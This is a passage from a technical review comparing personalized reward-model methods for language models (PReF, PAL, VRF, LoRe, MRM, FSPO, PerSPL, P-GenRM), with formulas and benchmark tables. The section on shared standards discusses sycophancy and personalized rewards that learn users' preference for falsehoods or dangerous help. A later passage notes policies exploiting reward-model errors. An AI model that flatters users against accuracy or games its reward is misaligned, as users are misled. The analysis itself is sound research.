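Suppose there are two base functions and the user has answered four questions with $d = (1, 0)$, choosing the first response twice and the second twice. The estimated weights are still zero, so each answer adds $\sigma'(0) = 0.25$ to the first diagonal entry of $H$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the diagonal entries are 1.1 and 0.1. Another question with $d = (1, 0)$ has an uncertainty of 0.95, while one with $d = (0, 1)$ has an uncertainty of 3.16. PReF would therefore ask about two responses that differ only on the second function. It steers a language model to write such a pair, so it doesn't have to find one in a dataset.

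Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to estimate the weights. In tests with simulated users, PReF needed only five answers from a user to beat a standard reward model. In a test with real people, GPT-4o's responses when steered by PReF won 67% of comparisons with its default responses. That figure alone doesn't show whether the responses fit each person's preferences or had become better for everyone.

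### PAL: distance from an ideal response

PAL, a method by Daiwei Chen and colleagues, assumes that each user has an ideal point and prefers responses close to it. For example, a user may like answers of about 200 words and dislike answers of 50 or 500. Distance from 200 words can represent this preference, unlike a score that only rises or only falls with length.

Bose and colleagues describe two versions. In PAL-A, the matrix $Q$ contains a few prototype points, and the user's weights $w_i$, again non-negative and adding up to 1, mix them into a personal ideal $Qw_i$. A small network $f$ maps this ideal and the embedding $e(x,y)$ of a response into a common space. With the sign chosen so that closer responses score higher, the reward is

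$$r_i(x,y) = -\big\| f(e(x,y)) - f(Qw_i) \big\|^2$$

Expanding the square for two responses A and B, with mapped positions $a$ and $b$ and a user at $p$, gives a gap of

$$2p^\top(a-b) - \big(\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2\big)$$

The second part is the same for everyone, and the first is linear in the user's position. PAL-A's score is therefore a shared score plus a personal weighted sum, which makes the method more similar to LoRe than its geometry suggests. PAL-A's mixing step also keeps $Qw_i$ between the prototypes, so if a user's ideal point lies beyond them, training can only find the nearest point on the edge.

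PAL-B makes the ideal depend on the prompt and measures agreement with an inner product instead of a distance. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe in which the basis functions combine one network's output for the prompt with another's output for the response.

### Variational reward factorization: how sure is the model about a user?

LoRe and PReF score responses for a new user with a single best set of weights, whether those weights were estimated from three comparisons or fifty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, April 2026) introduces VRF, a method that tries to account for how much data supports the weights.

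An encoder turns each comparison in the support set into a Gaussian distribution in a 64-dimensional space, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. VRF multiplies these distributions to get one for the user:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Comparisons with a small variance count for more, and each additional comparison narrows the result. Every basis function also has a Gaussian in the same space. VRF measures the Wasserstein distance from the user's distribution to each of these Gaussians and gives closer functions more weight, using a softmax so the weights sum to 1. Like VPL, VRF needs only a forward pass for a new user.

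The loss also changes. For a given pair of responses, let $m$ be the weighted average of the basis functions' score gaps and $s^2$ their weighted variance. The predicted probability is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

If two equally weighted functions give gaps of 3 and $-1$, then $m = 1$ and $s^2 = 4$. The ordinary formula predicts a 73% chance that the user prefers the first response, and VRF predicts 65%. If all the weight were on the function with a gap of 3, the variance would be zero and VRF would predict 95%.

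This adjustment measures how much the user's basis functions disagree, not how little data there is on the user. Someone with a firm, well-documented taste for half of each would get the same cautious 65%. The variance $\sigma_u^2$ reflects the amount of data, but it affects the weights only through its distance from each basis function's variance. If the basis functions all had the same variance, this part of the distance would be the same for each and cancel in the softmax.

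Contradictions between a user's comparisons do not widen the user's distribution. Two comparisons that each have a variance of 1 give $\sigma_u^2 = 0.5$ whether their means are the same or far apart. Lee and colleagues want users with scattered preferences to show more uncertainty, and one of their examples does show this, but the encoder would have to produce the extra uncertainty by assigning a larger variance to the individual comparisons.

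Still, replacing the cautious loss with the ordinary one reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 92.6% on PersonalLLM and from 61.8% to 58.2% on PRISM, where a pooled model scored 60.1%. VRF's probabilities on PRISM were also more realistic than the pooled model's, with an average log loss of 0.635 compared with 0.686. Always predicting 50% would score 0.693, so the pooled model's confident errors canceled nearly all the benefit of being right 60% of the time. Part of VRF's improvement may come simply from less extreme probabilities, which one could also get by scaling down the pooled model's scores, but Lee and colleagues don't test this.

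### The assumptions side by side

| Method | What represents a user | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that add up to 1 | Every taste is an average of the same few basis functions |
| PReF | Weights of any size and sign | Every taste is a weighted sum of the same few functions, some of them possibly reversed |
| MRM | Weights near a common starting point | As for PReF, and users differ only slightly in their weights |
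| PAL | A mixture of prototypes | Every user's ideal lies between the prototypes |
| VRF | A Gaussian compared with shared Gaussians | Tastes gather around a few centers |
| VPL | A vector in a smooth hidden space | Nearby vectors mean similar tastes, and most users are near the middle |
| FSPO with RAT | A written persona | A paragraph can express what drives a person's choices |
| FSPO without RAT, in-context reward models | The comparisons themselves | New users resemble the training users |

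No formula limits which tastes the in-context methods can represent, so they appear the least restrictive, but in practice they are limited by the users in the training data. If everyone in the data who likes short answers also likes blunt ones, the model has no examples showing that a person can like short answers without liking blunt ones.

An experiment with VRF partly tests VPL's assumption that users form one smooth cloud. VRF's training pulls users toward a mixture of several Gaussians. When Lee and colleagues replaced this mixture with the single standard normal distribution that VPL typically uses, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on PersonalLLM, to 91.7%, and by 1.6 points on PRISM. The larger drop on PersonalLLM makes sense because nearly every simulated user in their version follows just one of the ten underlying reward models, so users form separate clusters with nobody in between.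 The smaller drop on PRISM suggests that assuming clusters helps with real people too, though VRF's basis functions already favor clusters.

### How many users can eight answers separate?

According to Singh and colleagues, $N$ binary answers can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user, so eight answers can distinguish at most 256. Telling FSPO's 1,500 Roleplay personas apart takes at least 11 answers, since ten have only 1,024 possible patterns and eleven have 2,048.

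Reaching that minimum requires every question to split the remaining candidates in half. A question that 90% of them would answer the same way provides only 0.47 bits on average, and one that all of them would answer the same way provides none. A set of independent questions with 90% agreement would therefore have to be more than twice as long.

The structure that a method assumes reduces the number of patterns further. With two free weights, each comparison splits the plane of possible weights along a line through the origin. Eight such lines cut the plane into 16 sectors, so the model can distinguish only 16 kinds of user by their answers to eight fixed questions.

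| Model of a user's taste | Patterns it can produce on eight fixed questions |
|---|---|
| Two basis functions, weights adding up to 1 | 9 |
| Two basis functions, free weights | 16 |
| Three basis functions, free weights | 58 |
| No structure | 256 |

These small numbers make learning from few examples possible. When someone gives one of the other 240 patterns, the two-weight model treats part of it as error and fits a compromise. This filters out mistakes if the assumption is right, but discards real information about the person if it is wrong.

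The same geometry shows why adapting the questions to earlier answers helps. A fixed questionnaire would need 750 questions to separate 1,500 users described by two free weights, because $N$ lines make only $2N$ sectors. An adaptive one could halve the remaining range with each answer and finish in 11 questions, provided that suitable pairs of responses exist.

Responding well usually requires much less information than identifying the persona. Recommending a weekend activity requires knowing whether the user prefers museums to bars, and hundreds of the 1,500 personas may share that preference. If all users would prefer the same response, the model needs no comparisons from this one. This is how FSPO could do well on Roleplay with eight comparisons, three fewer than it would need to identify the persona.

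Wrong answers raise the number of questions needed. If a user answers wrongly 10% of the time, a question provides at most 0.53 bits. Separating 1,500 personas takes 10.55 bits, so the minimum rises to 20 questions. With 25% wrong answers, it rises to 56. *PerSPL*, which keeps LoRe's weighted sum and adds training on unlabeled responses, flipped a fifth of the labels in PersonalLLM. A model trained only on the resulting labels scored 81.5% on a dataset where accuracy with clean labels is close to the ceiling.

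Free-form messages or a chat history could reveal more about a person than binary choices, but Singh and colleagues used only choices because they think such a narrow representation may transfer better from simulated users to real ones. A real person's chat history could differ from a simulated one in many ways, whereas both kinds of user answer a comparison with a single bit.

### Two basis functions, or twelve?

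Cai and colleagues found that MRM gained almost nothing from more than two basis functions, which could suggest that people's tastes vary in very few ways. *PerSPL* also uses only two on PersonalLLM, Reddit TLDR and Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people compared anonymous chatbots. It uses five on HelpSteer2, where the researchers modeled each simulated user's preferences as a weighted sum of five quality ratings.

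PersonalLLM is a useful check because its simulated users are weighted sums of ten reward models, so the data has up to ten dimensions by construction. *PerSPL* still reports over 95% accuracy on it with two basis functions. The ten reward models agree on most pairs, judging by the pooled model's accuracy of about 89%, and two functions can capture most of the remaining differences. A few basis functions can therefore be enough for high accuracy even when users differ in more ways than that.

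Several other explanations are possible for the results on PRISM. Each person made so few comparisons that additional weights are hard to estimate, even if they correspond to real tastes. MRM also represents responses with frozen embeddings from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and that training may have discarded features on which people differ. Finally, MRM's inner step is small, so it makes little use of any weights.

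VRF performed best with eight basis functions on PersonalLLM and Reddit TLDR and with twelve on PRISM. This doesn't directly contradict MRM, since Lee and colleagues didn't test fewer than four and accuracy fell only slightly beyond the best value. VRF also fine-tunes its language model and gets the weights from an encoder, so it doesn't have to fit each weight to one person's few comparisons.

More data per person would help settle the question. The labelers in Reddit TLDR each made thousands of comparisons. If two functions were still enough when the researchers used all of these comparisons, the limit would come from the labelers' tastes or the embeddings rather than the amount of data. Even then, the result would apply to people who had learned a common standard for judging summaries, and users of a general assistant probably differ in more ways.

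### Users who agree on everything or on nothing

If all users had the same taste, the best personal weights would be the same for everyone, and any departure from them would fit noise. PersonalLLM can test this by degrees because its parameter $\alpha$ controls how the simulated users differ. At 0.001, nearly every user follows a single reward model. At 0.1, a typical user's weights are about as concentrated as an even mixture of two reward models. Users at 0.1 are still far from alike, although Lee and colleagues call this setting "near uniform". The table gives their accuracies in percent, for seen and unseen users together unless one group is specified.

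| $\alpha$ | Pooled | LoRe | PAL | PReF, seen users | PReF, unseen users | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 94.4 | 81.1 | 95.3 |
| 0.01 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 82.4 | 95.1 |
| 0.1 | 94.7 | 92.6 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 90.4 | 96.6 |

VRF's lead over the pooled model shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.9 as users become more alike. LoRe and PAL score below the pooled model at every level of similarity, which suggests that their personal weights reduced accuracy overall. But this result depends on the set-up. *PerSPL* uses frozen embeddings from a strong reward model and reports 94.3% for LoRe at $\alpha = 0.1$, about five points above its pooled model.

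These methods can use one user's choices to learn about another even when the two disagree, as long as their tastes are related. If two users disagree on every pair of responses, each one's choices reveal the other's, and PReF could represent both with a single base function and weights of 1 and $-1$. But if 20 users' reward functions were uncorrelated and varied equally, the best two base functions could account for only a tenth of the variation in reward between responses. A new user's reward function would also be unrelated to all 20, so even 20 base functions would not help.

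Singh and colleagues say that meta-learning needs a shared latent structure, such as common features or a common family of functions. They controlled disagreement among the users they generated for FSPO, so their results don't show how quickly performance would fall as that structure weakened. A direct test would keep the rate of disagreement constant and gradually remove the correlations between tastes.

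### A user outside the training range

PReF dropped from 94.4% on seen users to 81.1% on unseen ones. Both groups of simulated users come from the same distribution, so the drop doesn't show that PReF fails on new tastes. The groups differ in how much data PReF had: 45 comparisons for each seen user and nine for each unseen one. With free weights and so little data, it probably overfitted. VRF lost only half a point between the two groups.

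Lee and colleagues also compare which basis function dominates for seen and unseen users on PRISM. They conclude that the basis functions generalize because the two distributions look similar, but a random division of the same population would also produce similar distributions. To test whether the basis functions generalize to new tastes, one could use the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, hold out every user who follows one particular reward model, and test only on those users.

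VRF's uncertainty could be especially low for such people. Suppose that two basis functions are centered at $-1$ and $1$, with equal variances and a softmax temperature of 1. A user at 0.5 gets 88% of the weight on the closer one. A user at 3, far outside the two centers, gets more than 99.99%. The weights then look like those of a perfectly typical member of the group centered at 1, and the variance $s^2$ almost vanishes. VRF's training discourages such remote positions but doesn't rule them out for a new user.

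LoRe and PAL give no warning either, since they always return the best available mixture. A simple safeguard would be to test the personal model on a few of the user's choices not used for fitting, and use the pooled model if it predicts them badly. The user would then have to answer more questions than fitting alone requires.

### Tastes that change with the topic or over time

The same person may want short answers about code and long ones about history. LoRe and PReF can represent this because their basis functions depend on the prompt. One function could, for example, reward brevity only in answers about code. But if preferences about length were independent across ten topics, PReF would need ten such functions, and a user would have to answer at least one question on each topic.

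PAL-B's ideal point moves with the prompt, but the user's weights stay fixed, so the method assumes that the tastes of two people with equal weights change in the same way from topic to topic. VRF averages the positions of all comparisons in the support set, so a user with opposite tastes in two areas may be placed at a point between them that describes neither. Lee and colleagues list adaptation to the query and to changes over time as future work.

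The methods don't use the dates of the comparisons in a support set, which causes a different problem when a user's tastes change. Suppose a user chose long answers eight times last year and short ones three times this month. GPO, VPL and P-TTT ignore the order of the comparisons, so the older choices outweigh the recent ones. FSPO's model reads the comparisons in sequence, but it is trained on comparisons drawn at random from users with fixed personas, so its training doesn't teach it to give recent choices more weight. Discarding old comparisons would help when tastes change, but it would remove useful data when they are stable.

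Cai and colleagues acknowledge that MRM assumes static preferences and note that existing benchmarks mostly record preferences at a single point in time. The closest evidence on how preferences hold up over time comes from PRISM-X, where a model with user vectors learned from PRISM ratings kept a small lead over the pooled model when participants returned two years later. Some of what the model had learned apparently still applied, though the study can't show how much was out of date.

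### What should stay the same for everyone

A comparison records which response a person preferred, but not why. The person may have liked a clear explanation, a falsehood they wanted to hear, or help with something dangerous. The training loss makes no distinction between these reasons and fits them all as personal taste, so developers have to decide which preferences a model may learn.

Singh and colleagues kept value questions out of their main experiments and concentrated on recommendations, such as travel tips, where they expect any amplified bias to do little harm. They warn that using FSPO in political or value-based settings could trap people in echo chambers by reinforcing their biases, and could amplify harmful viewpoints. They say that neither problem has arisen in the trained model, but they built in no protection and leave that to future work.

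Leaving value questions out of the training data doesn't stop a model from personalizing its answers to them. When a user asks about abortion or immigration, their comparisons are still in the prompt, and their choices about family, religion or community life can hint at their political views. Other researchers work with such material directly. PRISM, which includes conversations about values and controversies, is a standard benchmark for LoRe, MRM and VRF, and Singh and colleagues also report a test on it.

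Models may learn mostly stylistic preferences from PRISM. Lee and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, describe the preferences behind each of VRF's basis functions. The labels include "conversational & natural" and "direct & structured", and none resembles a political position. However, the model based each label on ten comparisons and was instructed to give one description of what drove all ten choices, which favors general qualities over specific opinions.

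Cai and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on someone's past choices may amplify extreme preferences and narrow the views the person encounters. They add that personal rewards may be easier to exploit than pooled ones because they are learned from little data. A language model optimized against such a reward could produce responses that score highly but aren't what the user wants. MRM enforces no shared safety limits, so Cai and colleagues suggest adding constraints during meta-training or combining the personal reward with a shared safety model.

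How a method combines shared and personal scores matters. Suppose a harmful response has a shared safety score of $-5$ and a personal reward of 6, while a harmless alternative scores 0 on both. Adding the scores gives the harmful response a total of 1, so it ranks higher. A filter that first removes everything with a safety score below $-2$ would exclude it, however much the user likes it. LoRe's averaging gives weaker protection, since no user can reverse a ranking on which all basis functions agree. PReF lacks even this protection because it allows negative weights.

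Someone still has to set the standard that all users share, and that standard favors the values of those who supplied the data or wrote the rules. A safety model trained on pooled judgments has the same majority bias that personalization is supposed to correct. Singh and colleagues begin their case for FSPO with the concern that pooled training neglects minority viewpoints. The objection to shared values is strong for questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as how to weigh tradition against personal freedom. It is much weaker for facts, or for instructions that would help someone injure others, because the consequences don't depend on the user's taste.

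Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, falls on both sides of this division. Users may prefer a response because it agrees with them, and a personalized model that learns this will predict their choices better, which raises its pairwise accuracy. Judgments by a language model may also fail to reveal the problem. In Lee and colleagues' test of response selection, GPT-5.1 received the user's profile, including personal values, and picked the more appropriate response for that user, so an answer that endorsed a mistaken belief could have won.

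Cai et al. and Lee et al. do not measure sycophancy. One could test for it by personalizing a model separately with support sets from people who hold opposite opinions on a subject, then asking both versions factual questions about that subject with known answers. The responses could reasonably differ in tone and examples, but the share of correct answers should stay the same.

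## How the methods compare with prompting, fine-tuning and one shared model

Most papers on these methods compare a new method with older ones that the same researchers trained. The results can vary a lot depending on who does the training. For example, VPL scored 74.8% in its own paper and 50.2% in a later test on similar data. Studies that run several methods on the same users are more informative, though their results still depend on how well the researchers trained each baseline.

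### The October 2026 rerun

*PerSPL* introduces a new method and compares it with seven other models on four datasets. Most of the models score responses from the same embeddings, which come from the newer version of Skywork-Reward. The table gives accuracy in percent for unseen users. On Reddit TLDR, each seen user contributed 100 comparisons to training.

| | Reddit TLDR | Chatbot Arena | PersonalLLM | HelpSteer2 |
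|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per new user | 50 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Skywork-Reward, no further training | 64.6 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 67.4 |
| Pooled model | 64.3 | 78.1 | 89.0 | 63.2 |
| GPO | 64.6 | 77.7 | 89.6 | 66.4 |
| LoRe | 68.4 | 78.4 | 94.0 | 70.1 |
| MRM | 69.8 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 70.9 |
| PerSPL | 70.1 | 81.0 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| VPL, on GPT-2 | 56.9 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 59.6 |
| PAL, on OPT-350M | 56.4 | 58.4 | 85.2 | 56.9 |

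LoRe and MRM beat the pooled model by 3 to 8 points on three datasets, but only one of those, Reddit TLDR, contains real people's choices. On Chatbot Arena, where real people judged answers to their own requests, LoRe led the pooled model by 0.3 points and MRM trailed it by 0.9. That dataset has 38 suitable users and 571 test comparisons. Only about half of the comparisons come from unseen users, so LoRe's lead amounts to about one comparison and MRM's deficit to about three. Skywork-Reward predicted 76.9% of the choices correctly without further training, which suggests that most of them depended on qualities that nearly everyone values.

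VPL and PAL ran on the small, old language models in their released code, so their scores can't be compared with those of the other methods. The rerun doesn't include FSPO, P-TTT or a model fine-tuned on one person's comparisons.

### A weak pooled model

The pooled model is the weakest part of the rerun. On Reddit TLDR, it scored slightly below the Skywork model whose embeddings it uses, and on HelpSteer2, 4.2 points below. But in MRM's original table, pooled training on Reddit TLDR raised accuracy from 62.6% to 67.8%, even with older embeddings. The rerun's pooled model averages 63.8% over seen and unseen users, 6.1 points behind MRM. If it had reached 67.8%, the gap would be 2.1 points.

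Overfitting could explain this. Twenty seen users provide 100 comparisons each, or 2,000 in total, while even a linear layer on these embeddings has 4,096 weights. Such a layer can usually fit all 2,000 labels perfectly, so its accuracy on new comparisons depends on details such as when training stops. The pooled model's accuracy for unseen users had a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs, compared with 0.6 for MRM.

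An ablation in the same paper tests meta-learning more cleanly. PerSPL uses LoRe's reward formula, and one version of PerSPL trains only on labeled comparisons, without an inner and outer loop. This version scored 69.7% for unseen users on Reddit TLDR, against 69.8% for MRM, and 71.1% on HelpSteer2, against 70.9%. LoRe's released code scored 68.4% and 70.1% with the same formula, so the choice of training settings made a difference of at least one percentage point. With 10 to 50 comparisons per new user, these results provide no evidence that a meta-learned starting point beats a carefully trained set of shared basis functions.

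### What unlabeled responses add

PerSPL's contribution is to learn from responses that nobody has compared, which are easy to generate. Without a second response for comparison, the model must rely on a response's score alone, and Bradley–Terry scores are poorly suited to this. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the preferred response to the second.

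PerSPL therefore adds a penalty on the squared average of the two scores in each labeled pair. In the example, centering both pairs on zero would give scores of 0.5 and −0.5. PerSPL then estimates, separately for each user, how likely that user is to choose a response with a given score. If the estimate for an unlabeled response is confident enough, the response becomes an extra training example for that user. The system then trains a new model on the labeled and unlabeled data and repeats the process.

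The extra data raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for seen users and by 0.0 to 0.6 points for unseen ones. Without the penalty, the extra data reduced accuracy for seen users by 2.9 to 6.5 points. In a test on PersonalLLM with a fifth of the labels flipped, accuracy for unseen users rose from 82.7% to 84.8% when the unlabeled responses came from the same language models as the labeled ones, but fell to 82.5% when they came from two other models. Developers who try this should therefore generate the extra responses with the models whose responses their users have already judged.

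### Prompting a stronger model

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison with prompting. It uses filtered versions of Chatbot Arena (131 users) and PRISM (720 users) that keep conversations where personal taste is likely to matter.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, P-GenRM, trains a language model to write out its reasoning before it scores responses. The model reads three of the user's earlier comparisons, describes the user and what they probably want in the current situation, sets weighted criteria, and grades the two candidate responses against them. Zhang and colleagues first train it on examples written by OpenAI's o3, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for picking the response the user preferred and for setting criteria that match the user's stated preferences.

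| Model | Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | None | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | Comparisons | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | Comparisons | 58.7% | 57.1% |
| o3, prompted to set criteria first | Comparisons and a description | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| GPO, 8B | Comparisons | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL, 8B | Comparisons | 58.1% | 58.3% |
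| Pooled model, 8B | None | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, 8B | Comparisons | 72.7% | 65.3% |

Adding comparisons to the prompt of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points but left it far below the pooled model. The 70-billion-parameter version did hardly any better. o3, when prompted to describe the user and list criteria, did about as well as the pooled model on PRISM and slightly better on Chatbot Arena. However, its prompt also includes a description of the answers the user wants, which PRISM participants had written themselves, so o3's result on PRISM may not come from the comparisons alone.

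The version of o3 that Zhang and colleagues name dates from April 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. A benchmark from April 2026, described below, includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, but its main test doesn't give them the users' histories, so it doesn't show how well they can learn a person's taste from a few comparisons. Prompting a current model could plausibly beat many of the trained methods in the table.

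GPO and VPL fell about nine points behind the pooled model on Chatbot Arena even with an 8-billion-parameter backbone, so small backbones are not the only reason for their weak results. However, the pooled model had an advantage because it trained on the unfiltered data.

P-GenRM led the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM. The standard errors of each figure were about 2 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.6 on PRISM. P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With only one or two comparisons, it did worse than the pooled model, which knows nothing about the user. Zhang and colleagues suggest that three is the smallest number that can reveal a consistent pattern. But a third comparison adds at most one bit of information, so an eight-point jump is surprising, and the test is worth repeating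 with more users.

### Borrowing from similar users

When Zollo and colleagues introduced PersonalLLM in 2024, they tried to improve on plain few-shot prompting by adding examples from users with similar histories to the prompt. This performed slightly better than using the user's own examples alone.

Zhang and colleagues use a related idea to score responses. They sample several evaluations from P-GenRM based on the user's own comparisons, add evaluations based on similar users' comparisons, and combine the scores. The similar users' comparisons were useful only as a supplement. With eight evaluations from the user's own data, accuracy was 73.6% on Chatbot Arena and 65.8% on PRISM. Adding four similar users raised it to 74.3% and 67.5%, while relying on eight similar users alone lowered it to 66.9% and 57.7%.

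Including a larger number of similar users didn't always help. With sixteen evaluations of each kind, accuracy fell to 72.6% and 64.6%, below P-GenRM without extra evaluations. The formula averages the similar users' scores before adding them, so sixteen similar users have the same total influence as eight. The additional eight are less similar to the user, which probably explains the drop.

### The conflict over PRISM

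Singh and colleagues report that FSPO reached 82.8% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO, a much larger gap than any other study found.

| Study | Pooled model | Personalized model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, FSPO | 61.7% | 82.8% | 21.1 points |
| Cai and colleagues, MRM | 64.4% | 64.9% | 0.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, VRF | 60.1% | 61.8% | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, P-GenRM | 63.3% | 65.3% | 2.0 |

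The pooled models all score between 60% and 65%, although the studies prepare the data differently. Singh and colleagues are therefore unlikely to have simply used easier pairs, for example by dropping those with nearly equal ratings, since that would have raised their pooled model's score too. Zhang and colleagues' data does leave out pairs with close ratings, and their pooled model scored about the same as the others. It is still unclear why knowing the user helped FSPO so much more.

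A gain of 21 points would be possible if two equally large groups disagreed on 42% of the pairs. But FSPO would have to identify the user's taste almost perfectly from a few choices, while the other methods learned very little from the same participants. FSPO reads full text, but so does P-GenRM, so this isn't enough to explain the difference.

One possible cause is overlap between the support set and the test pairs. The opening turn of a PRISM conversation gives up to six pairs of responses. FSPO's algorithm draws the held-out comparison from outside the support set, but this rule alone doesn't keep other pairs from the same turn out of the support set. If the support set shows that the user preferred A to C and C to B, the model can infer that they preferred A to B without knowing anything about their general taste.

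The size of this effect would depend on how the researchers drew the support sets. Suppose each participant has six conversations with six opening pairs each, every ranking is equally likely, and the support set contains eight pairs drawn at random. The overlap would raise the accuracy of a guess from 50% to about 61%. If the support set contained all five other pairs from the same turn, accuracy would be 75%, because those pairs determine the answer unless the two responses are next to each other in the user's ranking, which happens half the time. Random overlap could therefore explain part of the 21 points, but probably not all of them.

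Cai and colleagues split PRISM by conversation, which keeps pairs from the same turn together. Zhang and colleagues' formulation takes a user's history from earlier turns. Both procedures prevent this kind of inference.

Other explanations are that FSPO's users had contributed to its training data, that they each supplied more comparisons, or that FSPO learns more from PRISM than the other methods do. None of the studies in the table tests these explanations. Running FSPO with Cai and colleagues' split would show whether the gap remains. Until then, 82.8% is weak evidence that FSPO predicts real people's choices better than the other methods.

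### Does higher accuracy lead to better responses?

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model predicts a choice between two existing responses. Users benefit only if the system then writes or selects better responses for them. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models with higher pairwise accuracy also lead to better responses.

The benchmark contains 2,830 questions, each from a different person and each with a checklist of what that person wanted to know. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the checklist and one that avoided it. Human annotators rated both highly for general quality, though the responses that avoided the checklist scored somewhat lower (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 or more).

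Ma and colleagues first measured the accuracy of six general reward models. They then used each one to choose the best of 16 responses from a small language model and, separately, to train that model by reinforcement learning. A larger language model graded the resulting responses against each person's checklist. Before this training, the small model's responses scored 0.136 on average. The accuracies below are averages over the benchmark's three subject areas.

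| Reward model | Accuracy | Score, best of 16 | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate model produced the best responses in both tests, but the least accurate one came second. The rank correlation between accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With only six models, a random ordering would give a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

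Ma and colleagues still conclude that their benchmark predicts performance well, partly because it scores above 0.9 on another ranking measure. That measure gives two thirds of its maximum score for putting the right model first, so a high score is little evidence that the other five are ranked correctly. Their results do compare favorably with those for the filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data that Zhang and colleagues use, where accuracy had a rank correlation of at most 0.14 with response quality.

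The reinforcement learning results also depend on Ma and colleagues' decision to set the penalty for drifting from the reference model to zero, which makes it easy for a policy to exploit errors in the reward model. Two of the six trained models were worse than the untrained one. None of the reward models received information about the user, so the experiment tests how useful pairwise accuracy is as a measure but doesn't evaluate few-shot personalization.

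Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM, a personalized reward model, to train Llama 3.1 8B on Chatbot Arena data. Three language models then graded how well its responses fit each user, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score rose from 2.95 to 3.32 with DPO and to 3.35 with reinforcement learning, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 3.16 without this training. They didn't train another model with a pooled reward for comparison, so the score might have risen because the model learned to write better responses in general, rather than responses suited to each user.

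### Choosing the best of 64 responses

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several few-shot methods for selecting responses. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, read a summary of the user's past reviews and wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit that user. Each method then picked one, and the researchers measured how closely the chosen explanation matched one in the user's own review style. They used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

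Ma and colleagues made labeled comparisons for the methods that need them by taking up to eight of the user's past interactions and labeling the response with more word overlap as preferred. They also trained their own small ranking network, which needs no comparisons from the user. Its inputs are the language model's internal representations of the user's profile and the response.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
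|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Ranking network, no comparisons | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge, no user description | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.138 |

The order differs markedly from that in the October rerun. GPO, which did no better than Skywork-Reward on Reddit TLDR, comes first here, while LoRe comes near the bottom. Ma and colleagues then gave each user another user's fitted parameters or comparisons, and the trained methods' scores changed by at most 0.0008. These methods had all learned which explanations resemble real reviews, and almost none of their success came from information about who wrote the review.

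Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the language model already had the user's profile, so all 64 responses were personalized before selection began. In that case, a shared selector can be good enough. The result might be different if the language model had no information about the user, or if the labels came from people's choices. Word overlap is also a narrow measure, since two reviews can express the same opinion in different words.

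The same swap would be a useful check in other evaluations of these methods, and it is much cheaper than a study with new participants.

### What each route costs

| Route | Training data from other users | Work for a new user | Extra text to read per response | Stored for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | None | None | All their comparisons | The comparisons |
| Pooled model | Comparisons | None | None | Nothing |
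| FSPO | Comparisons with user identifiers | None, or writing one description | All their comparisons | The comparisons |
| GPO | Comparisons or scores with user identifiers | Embedding the examples | None | The embeddings |
| VPL | Comparisons with user identifiers | One pass through the encoder | None | About 1,000 numbers |
| LoRe, MRM | Comparisons with user identifiers | Fitting a few weights | None | Those weights |
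| P-TTT | Comparisons with user identifiers | One pass over the comparisons | None | One vector per adapted layer |
| Fine-tuning for each user | None | A training run | None | An adapter or a full set of weights |

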